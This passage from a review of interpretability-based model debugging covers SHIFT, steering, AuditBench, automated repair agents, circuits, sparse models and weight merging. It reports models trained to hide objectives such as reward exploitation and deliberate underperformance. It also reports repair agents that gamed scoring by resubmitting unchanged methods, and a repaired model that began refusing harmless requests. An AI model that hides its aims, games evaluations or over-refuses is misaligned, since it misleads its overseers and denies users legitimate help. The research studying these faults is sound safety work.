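| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels that separated profession from gender. A person's judgement of what was relevant supplied the information missing from the training data. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

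This is the clearest demonstration of debugging by understanding, but the case was very easy. The model was tiny, there were only two professions, and the people who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the misleading cue. Someone who didn't know might still have noticed how many features were about women, but a subtler cue would be harder to spot.

Later work extends the method without making the task much harder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied a version of SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger, and used a language model instead of a person to judge the features. Removing features again made a biased classifier more accurate. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method called CircuitLasso on the same biographies. It needed fewer features and much less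 computing time than SHIFT, but a person still had to pick out the features related to gender.

Repairs of this kind usually have to remove many features together. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time. This never changed the predicted class of any picture, even when a feature was suppressed across the whole image. The features corresponded to relevant parts of the picture, but the classifier also relied on many others.

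### Changing what training can learn

COAR and SHIFT repair a model after it has acquired a fault. Another approach acts during fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring it.

This approach relies on steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity or removes one. For personality traits, the direction is called a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can compute one from a plain description of the trait. It averages the model's activity over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first. It repeats this at each layer and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting that vector from the model's activity as it runs suppresses the trait.

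During fine-tuning, developers do the opposite and add the vector. Suppose the training examples would pull the hidden state 3 units along the direction for a harmful trait. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they supplied those 3 units. If the developer adds the 3 units from outside, training doesn't push the weights to supply them, so the trait should disappear when the developer stops adding the vector after training.

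Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, deletes the direction instead. For a direction *v* of length 1, it replaces each hidden state *h* with *h − (h·v)v*. With *v* = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Changes along *v* can no longer reduce the training error, so the model has to fit the examples some other way.

Researchers have applied these ideas to models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training, for example on code with security holes. As with the biographies, the examples don't determine which of two things the model learns. It can fit the insecure code by learning a narrow habit or by taking on a generally malicious character. Blocking the direction for malice should leave only the narrow habit. This works only if someone names the unwanted trait before training begins and the direction captures it well enough that training can't produce the same behaviour in another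 way.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report results for a related technique in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop ways to make Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to give in to a user's mistaken belief. The best method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the copy. It closed 26.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The agents' best results with only plain fine-tuning were 4.5% and 6.0%, depending on the data allowed. They reached 18.7% when they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself but could not steer that copy.

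Most of the gain therefore came from the form of training, and steering contributed at most part of the remaining 7.7 points. The unrestricted agents could also use other techniques that the restricted ones could not. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Whether simpler methods work as well

A repair that uses a model's internals takes more effort than a new prompt or a round of fine-tuning, so it is worthwhile only if it does something they can't. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either.

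Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the conclusion about autoencoders. They report that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, in tests that included two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it and concepts from Stack Exchange forums. The original result may therefore depend as much on how researchers chose and used the features as on the features themselves.

In a different test, described by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect prompts with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals). The team expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on jailbreaks that weren't in that data.

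A linear probe trained directly on the model's hidden states was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden states also did worse than probes trained on the original states, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

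Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because of their own and other groups' negative results, though they still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling failures. A blog post about similar experiments, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which autoencoders looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the more basic problem that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

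The probe result undermines SHIFT less than it may seem to, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is supposed to detect. DeepMind had thousands of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. In the biography experiment, the labels could not distinguish profession from gender, and the faulty classifier was itself a linear classifier trained on those labels. So autoencoders are most likely to be useful when nobody can label the fault, but that is also when it is hardest to check whether they found the right thing.

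### Searching for a hidden fault

Auditing experiments test the first step of debugging, which is finding the fault. One group trains a hidden fault into a model, and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward system. In another experiment, access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough for auditors to identify the ones that deliberately performed below their ability.

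In *AuditBench*, which summarises both results, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out that human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. They replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to audit. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained half of the models on sample conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

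The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
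| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write a varied set of prompts, then return all the results together. None of them examines the model's internals. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them too little or too cautiously.

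Tools that examine or change a model's internals helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and then received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering hurt the agent in almost every setting, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

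Autoencoders did help with some behaviours. On one of the easier models, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent asked questions about these. But with each of two prompting tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

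For other behaviours, the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Its autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the fault. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their ranking therefore applies to the tools as used by this agent, and a more capable auditor might reverse it.

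AuditBench also tests only detection. The agent had to guess the behaviour but didn't have to find the mechanism behind it or repair it.

### Repairs by automated researchers

Chen and colleagues tested repair on a much larger scale. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults that arise without being planted, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents at a time worked on each fault in a small open model. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the scores, and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark data, and a method failed if it clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

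For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried the selected methods on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size, and the gains persisted. The repaired models also behaved better in nearly all of Petri's simulated conversations.

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this.

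This comparison strongly favours the agents. The human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The scoring was also harsh on untested proposals because it used a geometric mean, which gave a method zero overall if it failed to improve just one of the three to five benchmarks. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a better-controlled comparison, agents given a human idea as a starting point did about as well as agents that chose their own.

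Some of the successful repairs used the model's internals, but most of the proposed methods did not. Steering appeared in 24% of the 1,601 methods, including the winning one for sycophancy. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction linked to refusal. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Steering did not require the agents to explain how the fault arose, because they could compute a direction from contrasting examples alone.

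In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct the ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could only create training data, and made no use of the model's internals. Its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on a combined score for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The early version had already received some training on these problems, and the score covers only those ten, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

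Chen and colleagues also show that a repair can succeed on its own test and fail elsewhere. When agents worked on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes) with only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. In another experiment, agents tried to reduce ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the model had started to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed the check for such refusals reached 21.6.

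Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They excluded those attempts.

### Planted faults and natural ones

How much each experiment shows about debugging depends on where the fault came from and what the researchers knew about it beforehand.

| Experiment | Origin of the fault | What the researchers knew |
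|---|---|---|
| COAR, blue square | Planted in the training pictures | The trigger |
| SHIFT, biographies | Created by leaving out male nurses and female professors | The misleading cue |
| COAR, CelebA | A natural imbalance in the photographs | Which groups did badly |
| AuditBench | Planted by fine-tuning | The behaviour, though the agent did not know it |
| Automated repair | Ordinary training | The behaviour, but not its internal cause |

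Researchers who plant a fault can check whether a diagnosis is right. Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the cue, so they could measure whether the classifier had stopped using it. But planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity, whereas a fault that develops over all of training may be more diffuse. Their agent's success also depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a natural fault resembles more.

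With natural faults, researchers can confirm that the behaviour has become rarer, but they can't check a proposed cause against a known one. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by repairing faults without looking for their causes. Their approach needs a benchmark for each fault, and they acknowledge that it can't address faults that are too new or too rare to have one. They also didn't test whether their repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks.

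Smith and colleagues did trace one small natural fault to its cause. Using autoencoder features, they found that harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in a bracket, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. They made the formatting uniform without changing the language model. The autoencoders may not have been necessary, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns in data.

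## Are trained networks made of reusable parts?

A repair can succeed even if the repaired part would be useless elsewhere. Building new systems from understood parts has stricter requirements, and trained networks meet only some of them. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, researchers have found components that the same model uses for several tasks. But they have worked out complete mechanisms only in very small networks or in networks trained specially to be easy to take apart.

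### What a reusable part would need

An engineer who wants to build with a part needs four things:

1. The part can be isolated. It does its job alone, and removing it leaves other abilities intact.
2. Its inputs and outputs are known.
3. It works in a new setting, beyond the one where researchers found it.
4. Its interactions with other parts can be predicted before anyone joins them.

A sorting function in a software library meets all four requirements. It runs alone, takes a list and returns a list, works in any program that calls it, and changes nothing else. A component of a trained network may meet one requirement and fail the rest, so each requirement needs its own evidence.

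### Subnetworks for subtasks

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested isolation. They trained image models to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three, one shape was inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke one of these conditions. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn what a correct picture looks like as a whole.

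To find out which, they froze the trained network and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still detect "inside". If the network checks the conditions separately, those weights alone should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the rest of the network should do better on "touching". They ran similar tests on the number of shapes, and on grammatical agreement in a small version of BERT.

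The selected weights showed a statistically significant difference in all 16 combinations of model, task and subtask. The networks left after removing those weights did so in only 8. The removal test is stricter, because a search through many weights can find a subset that does a job even if the network never used it that way. Lepori and colleagues also searched networks with random weights as controls. Some results from trained networks, including one for counting shapes, did not differ significantly from these controls. So networks separate some subtasks, but not reliably. The method also finds only subtasks that the researcher has already thought of.

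A subnetwork can be isolated and still not be reusable. Csordás and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Lepori and colleagues, found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication inside one network. But when they isolated the weights that solved one part of a dataset, those weights often failed on other parts that combined the same operations in new ways.

### One circuit in two tasks

Reuse is easier to see when a model performs two tasks that call for similar steps. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two such tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with roughly 350 million parameters. In the first, the prompt says that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school, and the model has to finish a sentence about Robert giving a ring to someone, where the right answer is "Matthew". Earlier researchers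 had worked out the circuit for this task in a smaller GPT-2. Some attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then send a signal that reduces later attention to the repeated name, and mover heads copy the remaining name into the output.

The second task lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. To find the heads involved, Merullo and colleagues copied a head's output from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer. They let the change reach only selected later components and measured how much the answer changed.

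The most important 2% of heads for each task made up 32 different heads, and 25 of these (78%) served both tasks. The names task also used three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes whatever it attends to less likely as the answer. The colours task instead used three heads that gather information from the question. Such overlap isn't guaranteed, since the known circuit for comparing the size of numbers shares almost nothing with the names circuit. The 78% figure is rough because it depends on the 2% cut-off and there is no agreed way to measure overlap.

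GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

That figure is weak evidence about repair, because choosing the two wrong colours requires knowing the right one. The effect on the rest of the circuit is better evidence. When the researchers changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy rose to 81.5% and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as predicted from the names circuit. Using an interaction found in one task to predict an interaction in another is a small success on the fourth requirement.

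It is unclear how far this reuse extends. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a later study in which the names circuit carried over to reworded prompts, but with additional connections. The paper concludes that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

### Vectors that call a function

The evidence for transfer is stronger for function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot: cold, big: small", a language model can infer that the task is to give antonyms. A function vector is a single vector, taken from the model's activity, that represents that task.

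To extract a function vector for a task, researchers averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for that task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer showed what the task was, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads that did most to restore the right answers across tasks. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for the task. Adding it to a hidden state about a third of the way through the model should make the model do the task without any examples.

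Over six tasks, adding the vectors raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These tests used only questions the models could already answer when given ten examples, so the figures show how much of an existing ability the vectors can trigger. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

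Todd and colleagues also tried to build new functions by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector makes the model copy the first item, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the first country's capital. They combined these as follows:

*capital of the last = copy the last + capital of the first − copy the first*

The result should make the model answer "Paris". For GPT-J, the table compares this approach with giving ten examples in the prompt and with using a vector extracted directly for the combined task.

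| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Vector built by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Put the verb in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

In three of the eight combinations tested, the built vector worked better than putting ten examples in the prompt. In others it failed almost completely, and nothing in the vectors indicated beforehand which combinations would work. Composition is therefore possible here, but an engineer would have to test each case before relying on it.

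A function vector also contains much less than a function, because it only triggers a procedure that the model's later layers carry out. It is like a function's name in a program, which triggers code stored elsewhere. An engineer can use the vector in new prompts to the same model, but cannot extract GPT-J's translation ability by copying its French vector.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether a part works in a different network. An experimenter takes the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, freezes both, and trains a small map between them, often a single matrix. If the combined network works well, a simple translation is enough for the later layers to use the early layers' output. For example, if one network stores size in its first coordinate and colour in its second, and the other does the reverse, the map only has to swap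 the two coordinates.

A successful stitch shows that two networks represent information in compatible ways, but not that they compute it in the same way. The "parts" are large blocks of layers whose workings may remain unknown. Because the experimenter trains the map, it can also correct some mismatches that would otherwise cause errors. Stitching therefore provides evidence about transfer, but little evidence about the other three requirements.

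### Why parts overlap

The main reason to doubt that networks have clean parts is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe superposition as a hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with untangled parts.

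Suppose a layer represents "French" by the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" by (0.8, 0.6). To delete "French", an engineer projects it out, which sets the first coordinate of every hidden state to zero. This also changes "legal text" to (0, 0.6), shrinking its length from 1 to 0.6. The overlap causes problems even without the deletion, because a later component that detects French by reading the first coordinate gets 0.8 from an English contract.

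Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so the overlap between any two features can be much smaller. With an overlap of 0.1, deleting one feature shortens the other only to about 0.995 of its original length. But deleting 50 mutually perpendicular features that each overlap with "legal text" by 0.1 would shorten it to about 0.71.

Superposition makes the first two requirements harder to meet, because removing one part weakens others and a part's input includes traces of unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate the overlapping features in a model's activity, but they don't show how the weights compute those features. Two other approaches work on the weights themselves, either by dividing an existing model's weights into separate components or by training a new model to have less overlap.

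### Dividing the weights of an existing model

The reasoning behind the first approach, given in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that if training puts mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains those components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. But each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components each input would use, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings.

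Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components much smaller. Their method, SPD, works in four steps:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so overlapping mechanisms can still have separate pieces.
2. Small networks estimate each piece's importance for the current input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1.
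3. SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between its *g* and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output.
4. It also penalises high values of *g*, so that it counts as few pieces as possible as important.

A piece with *g* = 1 always stays whole, a piece with *g* = 0.3 may shrink to 30% of its size, and a piece with *g* = 0 may disappear. Removing pieces in random combinations catches dependencies that removing them all at once would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant, but removing only one changes it by 5.

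SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Its successor, VPD, samples random combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces and also searches for the most damaging ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method was allowed 38,912 pieces and ended up using about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each position in a text.

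Many of these pieces have a recognisable role, such as responding to an opening bracket. Pieces of the attention layers usually span several heads, which suggests a head is not the natural unit of a mechanism. Counts of shared heads, such as the 25 out of 32 in GPT-2 Medium, may therefore be an inaccurate measure of how much two tasks share.

The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability. With only the important pieces kept, the error in predicting text rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training compute. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces are also unsafe to remove. The divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such a search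 may not be desirable, but the result shows that they have not yet found every interaction that matters.

A small circuit can predict a model's output correctly and still be a misleading explanation of how the model works. In one case study, a circuit of 14 pieces identified some of the main steps the model used to close the angle bracket in "< u, v >", but left out much of what the model relied on. It predicted the closing bracket correctly, but failed completely when the researchers put back other pieces in the most damaging combination. For a nearly identical prompt, a circuit trained to withstand such combinations had 162 pieces.

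Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They picked a piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in unrelated text. With only ten examples, it had fewer near the emoticons but more in unrelated text. They acknowledge that they chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Engineers can therefore change a model's behavior by editing a known part, but so far this has worked no better than training with enough examples.

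### Training a model to have simpler parts

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the second approach. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

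The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them, so most of their inputs and outputs are used for something else.

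Another circuit shows how understanding a part can help predict its failures. The circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If each open bracket contributes 1, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues tried long lists and the model made this mistake, even when they tested the full network instead of the isolated circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. This is better evidence of understanding than a successful ablation, because knowing how the circuit works made it possible to predict a specific error on inputs outside the original test.

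Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Some overlap remains even in sparse models, especially in circuits for harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated procedure to explain single weights. The procedure explained at most 20–30% of the non-zero weights that strongly affected the sparse models' predictions, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

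To apply the method to an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it. Learned maps called bridges connect the two models at every attention step and feed-forward block. This resembles stitching, except that the sparse model is also trained to match the ordinary one. The training objective favors reproducing the ordinary model's output even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

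They then changed the quotation-mark signal in a four-layer sparse model from double to single and sent the change across a bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results suggest that people can steer an ordinary model by editing a readable one. They don't show that the ordinary model contains the same circuit, because training had pushed the sparse model to translate between the two.

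### Turning a network into a program

If researchers fully understand a network, they should be able to rewrite it as ordinary code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each. The system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights by changing coordinates and rounding numbers that are almost whole. It checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce each update and writes them as a Python program.

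In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, which here were the current digit of the answer and the carry, so the network had learned something like the addition method taught in school. To find whole numbers, MIPS looks for even spacing in the hidden values. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2.

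MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of each task, solved 30, but it missed 13 that MIPS solved. That comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't show how current language models would perform. Michaud and colleagues also left out tasks that their networks had not learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks even though the networks were tiny and made no errors. MIPS depends on hidden states that represent a few bits or whole numbers, and there is little reason to expect such hidden states in a large language model.

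### How far each requirement has been met

| Requirement | Where it has been met | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Simple circuits in sparse models with up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | In an ordinary 67-million-parameter model, removing "unimportant" pieces can still wreck the output |
| Known inputs and outputs | A few hand-studied circuits, and the programs MIPS extracted | Most components also have connections that nobody has explained |
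| Use in a new setting | Function vectors in models of up to 70 billion parameters | The vector works only in a model that already has the ability |
| Predictable interactions | Individual predictions, such as the bracket error and the effect of inhibition heads | Nobody can say in advance which function vectors will combine |

Transfer has the broadest support, but most of the evidence is for signals that trigger an ability rather than the mechanism that carries it out. The other three requirements have been met only for narrow tasks in small models. No one has yet taken an understood mechanism out of one large language model, put it into another and predicted how the combined model would behave.

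The programs from MIPS come closest to meeting all four requirements, because they are ordinary software that an engineer can read, run separately and call from other code. But each one replaces an entire small network, and nobody has extracted a comparable program for one part of a large model while leaving the rest in place.

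## How are pre-trained models combined by adding their weights?

Merging combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights. It uses whole models rather than parts whose function is understood. The models must have the same architecture, and merging works best when they all started from the same pre-trained weights. Even then, the merged model usually does each task somewhat worse than the model trained for that task.

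### Adding and subtracting task vectors

The simplest merge is an average, in which each weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the original models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, turned this into a more general method. They define a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

*τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)*

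To build a new model, they add task vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a scaling factor *λ*:

*θ(new) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …*

Suppose one weight is 5 in the base model, 7 in a version fine-tuned for translation and 4 in a version fine-tuned for summaries. The entries for this weight in the two task vectors are 2 and −1. With both scaling factors *λ* at 0.5, the merged weight is 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5, which is also the mean of 7 and 4. Averaging is the special case in which every *λ* is one divided by the number of models. Ilharco and colleagues instead chose *λ* by testing different values on held-out data.

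Adding a task vector to a model is meant to add a skill. In one test, CLIP, an image-and-text model, was fine-tuned separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. When two task vectors were added to the base model, the merged model kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) later tested the same method on several CLIP and T5 models and found that merged models kept between about 77% and 91%.

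Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove a behaviour. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on abusive online comments, which made it more toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They used a classifier to rate the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each version, and used perplexity to measure how poorly each version predicted Wikipedia text (lower is better).

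| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction did better than fine-tuning on polite comments and raised perplexity only slightly. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the original model wrote only about 48 toxic texts in 1,000. The drop to about 8 shows that toxic text became rarer, but doesn't show that the model lost the ability to write it.

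In a similar test on the largest CLIP model, subtraction reduced average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of pictures, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

Ilharco and colleagues also combined addition and subtraction to form analogies. Suppose someone has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. They can build a vector for judging Yelp reviews as follows:

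*Yelp sentiment ≈ Amazon sentiment + (Yelp text − Amazon text)*

The two "text" vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews. Using them raised the Yelp accuracy of the small version of T5, a text model, from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. With the large version, accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%.

### Why an average can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks could easily produce a bad one, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Researchers check for this by measuring the loss (the model's error) along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of the two endpoints. If both networks have a loss of 0.3 and the loss peaks at 2.1 between them, the barrier is 1.8. If the loss never rises above 0.3, the barrier is zero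 and the networks are called linearly mode-connected, so their average also has a loss of at most 0.3.

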